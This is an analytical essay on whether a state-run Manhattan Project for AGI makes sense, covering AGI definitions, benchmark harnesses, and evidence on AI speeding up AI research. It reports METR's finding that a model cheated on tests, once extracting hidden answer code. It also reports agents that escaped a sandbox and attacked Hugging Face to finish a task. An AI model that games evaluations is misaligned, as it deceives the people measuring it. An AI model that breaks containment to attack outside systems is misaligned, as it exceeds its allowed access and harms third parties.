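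Schneier and Sanders think the labs would still be valuable to society if their businesses failed. Both labs began as alternatives to the big technology corporations but, they think, came under the same pressure from investors. They argue that state control would let the labs develop AI as a public good. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so someone who sees AI as a normal technology could accept it. If rivals can match a leading model within months, that is also a reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead for long.

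The obvious objection to taking over two very expensive companies is that a government could build a public service on cheap open models instead. Schneier and Sanders had themselves proposed something similar in June. *Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) explains that they shared Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but opposed his half stake, and wanted public institutions to develop and run their own models under democratic control. A failed lab could supply the staff and equipment for that, and would be cheap if investors had already given up on it.

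### The premises behind each case

The security case for a single project, which draws on Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris, depends on these premises:

1. Companies can build superintelligence within a few years, and officials would know when they had it. Critics reply that AGI is not a deliverable like the bomb.
2. The first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This fails if there is no threshold that gives the first to cross it a lasting lead.
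3. Companies can't protect their weights unless the state takes charge. Separate security rules for each company might be enough, and secrecy has costs of its own.
4. The state can bring together the necessary money and people. Objections about spending and hiring apply here, with less force against Harris and Harris.
5. Civilian uses can wait. People who think national power comes from widespread adoption deny this.
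6. The government would be a safer holder of this power than a company. Narayanan and Kapoor object to concentrating it in either.
7. The people in charge could control what they had built. Many who expect superintelligence doubt this most of all, and consider the race itself the danger.

Ackerman's argument depends on the sixth premise and two of his own: that AI is, or soon will be, a weapon of mass destruction, and that the state may take it without paying. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the claim about weapons because they expect AI to remain a tool.

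Schneier and Sanders's argument depends on the labs failing as businesses, remaining useful to the public afterward, and doing better under public control than under a new private owner. The objection that state ownership slows the spread of AI applies to their argument, but the objections about the bomb analogy, AGI thresholds and races don't.

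## Whether AGI is a deliverable in the way the atomic bomb was

The security case for a state project assumes that officials would know when they had AGI. The people who ran the bomb project did not have to worry about recognizing success, because whether a bomb will explode is a yes-or-no question of physics.

### The threshold in the metal

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the rare isotope that the Oak Ridge plants separated, the nucleus usually splits and releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape through the surface, and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. When k is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. The reaction runs steadily when k is exactly 1, as in a power station,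 and grows when k is above 1.

In a bomb, the chain reaction grows very fast. If each fission causes two more, one fission leads to 2⁸⁰ fissions after 80 generations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. A generation takes around ten billionths of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second.

For a given design, k depends on how much metal there is. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many neutrons escape. A bigger lump keeps more of them, and the mass at which k reaches 1 is the critical mass. For a bare sphere of uranium-235 it is about 50 kilograms, and a heavy casing that reflects neutrons back in lowers it considerably. Physicists could calculate the critical mass before anyone had enough material to test it. Their first answers were poor, such as the 600 grams or so that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls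 got in Britain in 1940. But there was a right answer, and better measurements moved the estimates toward it.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago proved that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself by pushing k, the neutron multiplication factor, just above 1 in the first reactor. By 1945 the physicists were confident enough in the uranium design that the army dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without first detonating one. The plutonium bomb was harder because explosives had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides, so the project tested that design at Trinity on 16 July. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and used the distance they flew to estimate that the explosion was equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT. The official figure is about twice that, but nobody there could have doubted that the bomb had exploded.

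Managers could also see how far they had to go by comparing the amount of uranium a design needed with the amount Oak Ridge had shipped.

### A goal without a finish line

Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They think building the bomb made sense as a goal because everyone could observe success and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no level of capability matters much more than the levels just below and above it, and AI's economic effects will depend on decades of adoption.

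Narayanan and Kapoor were writing after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use tools while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, and the commentator Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better system built the same way. It would beat any human at chess by downloading and running a chess engine, but it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it. They think such a system would arguably meet some definitions of AGI but would probably fail badly at many real tasks.

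They conclude that with a Manhattan Project for AGI, there would be no way to know when the government had reached the goal or how much more it had to invest. Not knowing the remaining investment may be the bigger problem for budgeting. Congress can accept an uncertain completion date, as it does for most weapons, but overseeing a program is harder when nobody can say whether it is half finished.

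Martin and Halina had made a similar contrast in 2019. They wrote that building a bomb was a complicated but clear problem, because physicists knew that enough of the right atoms in a small enough space would explode and had only to work out how to pack them. They saw no comparable set of problems for AGI, and pointed to research on animal minds, where scientists still struggle to agree on what counts as general intelligence or how to test for it. They acknowledged that narrow systems usually have a clear criterion, such as outperforming the best human at one task. But a government that wants face recognition and missile guidance has two separate narrow projects rather than an AGI project.

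Martin and Halina also thought the science wasn't ready, because nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. A year later, John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas pointed out in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that this objection can go out of date. They asked how anyone could tell that AGI was "a Manhattan Project away", a stage they call the runway. By then, researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and engineers can work on a list of remaining problems in parallel. They borrow the term "surface area" for how easily a problem divides up. Work on the atomic bomb had reached this stage by 1942. Levin and Maas think that in 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because no one knew what to spend it on.

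They describe three possibilities for AGI. The runway may still lie ahead, which in 2020 they thought most likely. The field may already be on it without knowing, if AGI needs only bigger models and more computing power. Or there may be no runway, because one last insight will suddenly make AGI possible with existing systems, in which case a crash program would have had nothing to work on beforehand.

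Levin and Maas's main evidence that AGI was not yet close enough for a large, concentrated effort to reach it was the lack of funding. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, though five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. If anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was that close, they reasoned, some rich investor would surely be funding the effort. Spending now points the other way. Levin and Maas put a Manhattan-sized effort at about $80 billion a year, and forecasts for the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending in 2025 alone were several times that. This is a noisy signal, because much of the money pays for data centers that serve today's customers. Still, anyone who repeats Martin and Halina's point about immature science in 2026 has to explain why so many investors disagree.

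The leaders of the bomb project, though, knew both when to start and when to stop. If Levin and Maas's second possibility is right, a government could sensibly start funding progress toward AGI tomorrow and still have no equivalent of the Trinity test to show that the work was done.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, adds that nuclear weapons and AI models are handled differently after delivery. Nuclear states practice what the Pentagon calls surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. They guard each warhead and build in ways to prevent unauthorized use. AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible, and Gibbons worries that somebody will use a released model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. A state project could narrow this difference by locking its model away, as Aschenbrenner would like.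 But a model does nothing useful until people use it to solve problems, whereas a bomb can deter attacks while it sits in a bunker.

Gibbons agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor only that nuclear thinking misguides AI policy, and she does not hold the normal-technology view. She thinks advanced AI may need strict limits on self-improvement, and she wants to give the government time to deal with the technology's dangers.

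### What four definitions would count as success

In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like that a system meeting this definition would obviously matter, but they object that it describes the state of the world more than a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't allow. An official using this definition would have to wait until AI had been widely adopted before declaring success.

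In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI in measurable terms, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from a standard model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, adapt the tests to machines, and score ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. The average is an AGI score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent is AGI. None of the systems they tested reached 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to judge claims of AGI, describes the results as jagged, with high scores for knowledge and serious gaps elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories.

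*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average score can hide a missing ability. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory. Its average is 90, which makes it look nearly finished. The same system would get 0 if the scorer multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, so the result can change with the scoring method alone.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition is about learning, so a system that already knew everything but learned slowly would not qualify. The USCC definition is the most demanding of the four if we take its requirement of surpassing the sharpest minds literally.

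| Definition | What counts as success | When an official could tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | AI does most paid work better than people | After long adoption, and only for work that society lets AI do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on adapted human cognitive tests | In a laboratory, once the parties accept the scoring rule |
| ARC Prize | AI learns any human skill from as little experience as a person needs | Never completely, since no test covers every skill |
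| USCC | AI beats the best person at every task | After somebody decides which tasks to include |

These definitions already lead to different verdicts on a real product. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize published very strong results for the model the same day but wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

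### Turning the Commission's sentence into a test

A buyer normally runs an acceptance test before paying for something complicated. If Congress funded the program the Commission asked for, a contracting officer at the Pentagon might have to write such a test for AGI.

She starts with the tasks. "All cognitive domains" is too broad to test, so she borrows the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use and has experts write 20 tasks for each. She keeps all 200 secret so that no company can train on them. She has already made some large decisions. Her list may leave out running a negotiation or writing a good novel, and if she adds those, she needs judges to score them.

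The Commission's wording allows two pass marks. A system is "as good as" human capabilities if it matches a panel of competent adults on each task. To "surpass the sharpest human minds", it has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best translator at translation, and so on through all 200 tasks, which no human would come close to doing.

Then she has to decide how reliable the system must be, and small changes in wording can have big effects. Suppose a system succeeds at each task 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the contract requires success on all 200 tasks, the chance of passing is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If it requires only 190, the system is almost certain to pass. To have a 95 percent chance of passing the strict version, a company would need a system that failed fewer than three times in 10,000 attempts.

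The rules on tools may be the hardest to write. If the system may use the internet, it can download a chess engine. The rules must also cover how many copies may work together, for how long, and with how much computing, and whether the human experts may use AI too. If the experts may, the standard rises every time a better model comes out.

A national program could easily afford the testing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is a task that takes an expert a week, producing human results for comparison takes around 60 years of labor. The pass mark is harder to settle, because 95 percent and 100 percent are both defensible and no fact about the world determines which is right. A nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining when the multiplication factor k reaches 1, but no comparable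 change occurs when an AI system's score reaches 95 percent.

### One model, several verdicts

A test result from September 2026 depended on the choice of tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Astra's best score there was 62.7 percent, and the run cost about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 percent in that harness, and the run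 cost about $19,000.

With a pass mark of 95 percent, Astra passes in OpenAI's harness but fails in the standard one. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness, far above its best result in the standard one.

Using OpenAI's harness doesn't seem like cheating, because it gives the model something closer to a human player's memory of what she was thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect that July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that wanted to use Astra would probably care more about the higher score, because it would be buying the whole system. ARC Prize has good reason to care about the lower score too, since it thinks a future AGI should manage without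 special help and it needs to compare companies fairly.

Many readers never saw that fair comparison, which is the most useful one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. TNW also relays Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. The reported hallucination rate for Astra went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and then back. No contracting officer should accept a supplier's own numbers when they are revised like this. On the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, TNW found Astra level with the model it replaced.

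Sol itself had caused trouble for the testers at METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI can handle. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested on the same setup. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide what to do with such attempts:

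| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year, and the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a contract required a horizon of one working week (40 hours), Sol would fail the requirement under the first rule and meet it under the other two.

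METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. So experts can reach a sensible judgment without a robust measurement, at least when a system is well short of the line. The evaluator's independence would matter more for a system closer to the line. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared. METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

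### A vague label can cover a sharp change

All this supports the claim that there is no agreed test for AGI, but it does not show that AI's effects will arrive gradually. Health officials can disagree about when an outbreak becomes a pandemic, but the outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average and shrinks if each infects fewer. That threshold is as sharp as the one for a chain reaction in uranium, even though it isn't part of the official definition of a pandemic.

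Narayanan and Kapoor nearly conflate the two claims when they ask whether such a momentous milestone shouldn't be obvious once somebody has reached it. History suggests it needn't be. Splitting uranium was a crucial step toward the bomb, but when Fermi's group in Rome did it in 1934 by firing neutrons at the metal, they thought they had made new elements. Chemists in Berlin found the real explanation more than four years later. In fairness to Narayanan and Kapoor, splitting uranium also had no effect on the world until many people had done much more work.

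People who see AI as a normal technology rest most of their case for gradual effects on other arguments. They expect adoption to be slow. They also expect rivals to copy any breakthrough within months, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly for private companies. Finally, they distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings let it do. They argue that people decide how much power to give AI, so no level of capability would put it in control of humanity.

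The last of these looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to Gibbons, the agents set up their own message board, divided the work among themselves, found a flaw that let them out, and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed to finish their task. Nobody had chosen to give them that power. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had designed a bad sandbox and can design a better one. But the incident suggests that a system's power depends partly on its capability.

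Advocates of a state project can also use Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that self-improving AI might bring a discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems for self-improving AI, but they say no definition of AGI would identify it, because a system could be AGI and far from improving itself, or close to improving itself without being AGI. The advocates' natural response is to make self-improving AI the project's goal instead of AGI.

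### Aiming at something narrower

An automated AI researcher is the obvious substitute for AGI as the deliverable. It would matter more to Aschenbrenner's argument than AGI does, because he expects the decisive lead to come from machines doing research. A government could also measure its output by giving the same research problem to two similar teams, one with the system and one without, and seeing how much sooner the first finished. Officials would still have to choose the problems and decide how much human help to allow. METR's verdict on Sol shows that evaluators can already answer this kind of question in an easy case. But the boundary of what counts as an automated researcher is getting blurrier, since OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

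This reply answers the objection that the people running a crash program would not know what they were building, but only for a different program from the one the Commission described. The case for that program also depends entirely on whether automated research would produce a sudden lead.

Advocates can also say that contracts exist to deal with vague goals. A past contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, offers some evidence. Microsoft could lose access to future models when OpenAI achieved AGI, and at first OpenAI's board alone could declare this, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. In October 2025 OpenAI announced new terms, under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. As a further safeguard, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until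 the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to passages collected by the programmer Simon Willison. The two companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI was unchanged. They later renegotiated and dropped the AGI provision, at least according to the trade site AI Productivity.

Two rich companies with every reason to get the wording right thus relied first on one side's opinion, then on a panel and a calendar date, and then apparently gave up. A contract can specify who decides and when the rights expire. It can also tie payment to a score on a named test, but then the supplier will work on that test. Narayanan and Kapoor have long complained that developers learn to beat benchmarks without making anything more useful. Secret tasks and outside examiners would reduce the problem, but the government would still be buying only what it had managed to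 specify in the contract.

A government might not need a defined endpoint if it only wants to stay ahead of China, and the Commission's phrase was "U.S. AGI leadership". Leadership is easier to measure than AGI because two models can take the same test in the same harness, and a flaw in the test matters less if it affects both equally. But a program to stay ahead has no natural end. It would be more like the Cold War's permanent weapons budgets than the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce a bomb.

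The idea of AI as a smooth, gradual technology is least comforting for military uses, which Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out of this essay. Steady improvement in a model can take a defender from rarely losing to usually losing. If a cyberattack needs ten steps in a row to succeed and a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, the whole attack works about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it works 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it works 60 percent of the time.

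OpenAI already treats something like this as a threshold. Astra was the first model it placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios's summary, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber features to a small group of trusted testers. An announcement that a model has reached this level plainly has implications for policymakers, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a company's announcement of AGI would have none.

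It is, however, an argument for a cyber program, which can have a proper acceptance test. An agency can build a copy of a defended network and see whether the system gets in. Martin and Halina said this sort of narrow project would have clear criteria, and officials could run it without settling what AGI means. The standard for passing would keep changing, because defenders can use the same models to find holes first. Anthropic initially shared its Claude Mythos 5 model with only a few trusted organizations so that they could do this.

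## Whether AI that does AI research would create a decisive threshold

A state project that aimed to build an automated AI researcher would at least have a goal its managers could explain. The first country with such a system could use it to build a better one, and that one to build the next, while everyone else still relied on human researchers. This would give the country a decisive strategic advantage only if research sped up a great deal and rivals stayed behind long enough for the lead to matter.

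People use the term for this process, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in conflicting ways. Two METR researchers pointed out in a July note (METR, 2026) that some apply it to any feedback from models into model development. Others require growth faster than exponential, or AI that needs no human help. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He was describing researchers and models building the next models together, according to *2027*, by the anonymous blogger therandomarchivist, and that is RSI only in the loosest sense.

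### How the loop works

Better algorithms get the same capability out of less computing, so using one on the same chips gives a more capable model. That model does more of the next round of research, so the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each further one takes more effort.

The simplest case assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Software quality here means how much research the AI can do on those chips in a month. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles software quality, and slows down if quality less than doubles.

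Suppose the first doubling of total research takes a year and makes the software four times as good. The second doubling needs twice as much work, but the AI now works four times as fast, so it takes six months. Suppose instead that each doubling of research makes the software only 41 percent better, so it takes two doublings to make the software twice as good. The second doubling then needs twice the work at 1.41 times the speed, and takes 17 months.

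| Doubling of total research | Software quality quadruples each time | Software quality doubles each time | Software quality rises 41 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 6 weeks | 12 months | 34 months |

If quality quadrupled every time, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so the pattern must break before then. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for that mathematical extreme. They ask about a milder "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or chips.

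They also drop the assumption that AI does everything. Their condition multiplies three numbers, each giving the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Suppose the return to research is 1.5 and capability improves at the same rate as algorithms. If research effort rises only 0.5% for each 1% rise in capability, because research also depends on people and experiments, the product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Since this is below 1, the feedback loop fades. Giving AI more of the work could raise the product above 1.

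Past data don't determine even the first number. Cunningham and colleagues would measure it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that leading labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year, that the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. On those figures, research effort grew about threefold a year. This rough calculation gives a return of 1 using an estimate that algorithms for the main training stage also improved threefold a year, and about 2 using an estimate that the whole process improved tenfold.

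### Chips, experiments and other limits

An AI with good ideas still has to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. If a lab ran ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments, though they might also design better experiments and need fewer. One attempt to measure how far labor can replace experiments was inconclusive.

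AI will also help with some parts of the work more than others, which could produce what the economists call a growth spurt. If two steps in training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 percent. Even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only half, so the gains eventually stop. While a spurt lasts, it could easily look like the start of an explosion.

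Some skeptics put more weight on such limits. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that more agents and compute will bring more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In METR's July note, the two researchers take the possible bottlenecks seriously but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

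Skeptics can't rely on a ratio below 1 either. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note that assumes no added chips and a ratio of 0.7, at which the loop fades. The model still produces 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after AI takes over all AI research. That result depends on one author's guesses about the other parameters, and no lab has automated all of its research. But advocates of a state project don't need a runaway loop if one such year would put the country far enough ahead.

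### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. therandomarchivist reports that, on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's measured AI research tasks in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

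The company also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so some of the extra code may be waiting for review.

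In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built its "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. These figures measure how long agents run, which is a poor guide to what they achieve. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but the company's compute had grown significantly too.

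The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's own estimate had been at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

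The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index and mostly cover tasks with clear answers. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, but he accepted that their absence made METR's work harder to check.

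*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said, in interviews and informal polls, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate and models were still improving only about twice as fast, something other than staff effort, such as the supply of chips for experiments, would have to be limiting progress. Staff may also be overestimating how much AI helps them.

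A lab can double its pace without having a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues tried to check for such a loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents came out, the gain has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, that compounds to about a 2.4-fold increase in research productivity, compared with the roughly fourfold increase required. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the gain per point has been rising. The calculation predates METR's November assessment, which would probably raise the 9 percent figure.

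*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews the experiments and reaches a compatible conclusion. Systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but nobody has yet shown that this process reliably accelerates.

The newest results point toward a stronger feedback loop, though several are available only secondhand. Therandomarchivist reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating. In one test, Astra cut the training time of a small language model by 43 percent on average. The task is narrow and anyone can check the result in minutes, so AI should improve at tasks like this first. Research judgment is harder to measure. On a benchmark called TasteVal, AI's performance doubled about every three months when measured by experimental compute, but only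 every 14.6 months when measured by the final quality reached on a fixed budget. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found on 20 November that even public models were becoming harder to measure.

### Whether anyone would see the threshold

If AI that improves AI has a tipping point, advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI have found a real counterpart to critical mass. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the comparison almost exact by deriving a "reproduction number" for AI research. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 the effects die away. The tipping point doesn't correspond to a particular level of capability. A lab could cross it before progress visibly sped up, or make very rapid progress without crossing it.

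This is a problem for a government that wants to reach the threshold first. Fermi could watch his neutron counters, but the managers of an AI project would have to estimate several uncertain quantities and might learn only afterward that they had succeeded. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

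### How long a lead would last

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. That summer, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, which closely followed the American plutonium design. The monopoly also did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years.

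Leads in AI have been much smaller. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, scored 1,424. By the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 percent of the time. The best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3 percent, a small gap but wider than the 0.5 percent of August 2024.

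These scores don't give the lag in months, and they probably understate the lead that matters here, because votes on chat answers are a weak test of research ability and the leaderboard leaves out unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. A rival that matched Anthropic's public models could still be well behind its unreleased ones.

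Advocates can also reply that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help design its successor. If a rival with the same chips starts six months after the leader in the earlier case where software quality quadruples, the leader's software is 1.8 times as good as the rival's at that point, 4 times as good a year later, and 9 times as good three months after that, although the rival is still exactly six months behind. In the case where quality rises only 41 percent, the leader's advantage shrinks from 21 percent to 14 percent over the same 15 months. So a lead of a few months could be decisive or matter very little, depending mostly on how strong the loop is.

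That calculation assumes the rival copies nothing, but the rival could steal the model, hire people who know the methods, or find the same methods itself. McCandlish's reason for the redactions implies that other developers could use the details quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say AI is speeding up their research, so a single company would be unlikely to remain the only one with this feedback loop for long. A state project that pooled their work could have a longer lead over China than over any American rival, but only if it kept its work secret.

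### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a sudden break

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be a sudden break, mainly because they expect rivals to copy breakthroughs quickly and obstacles outside the laboratory to slow everyone down. Cunningham and colleagues, who don't present themselves as adherents of the normal-technology view, show how part of this argument could hold even if AI research accelerates. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which produce economic value. A loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep improving at optimizing code while improving much more slowly at work where good data are scarce and success is hard to verify. METR's finding fits this possibility, since it concerns well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues add that gains could eventually spill over into the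 rest of the economy.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can point to how fast AI spread inside the labs. At OpenAI, agents' total work time rose from less than people's to three times as much within a few months, without a long wait for researchers to reorganize around the new tool. Adoption is easiest in a lab, because the staff are experts, the work is mostly software and they can check results quickly. But labs are also the only places that have to adopt AI this quickly for it to speed up its own development.

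The critics have also been changing their forecasts in one direction. According to therandomarchivist, the AI Futures Project wrote on 10 November that, mainly because of METR's findings, all six of its researchers now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. One of the project's extrapolations, which assumes that the recent pace continues, puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 65 percent. The six were reacting largely to one study of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be.

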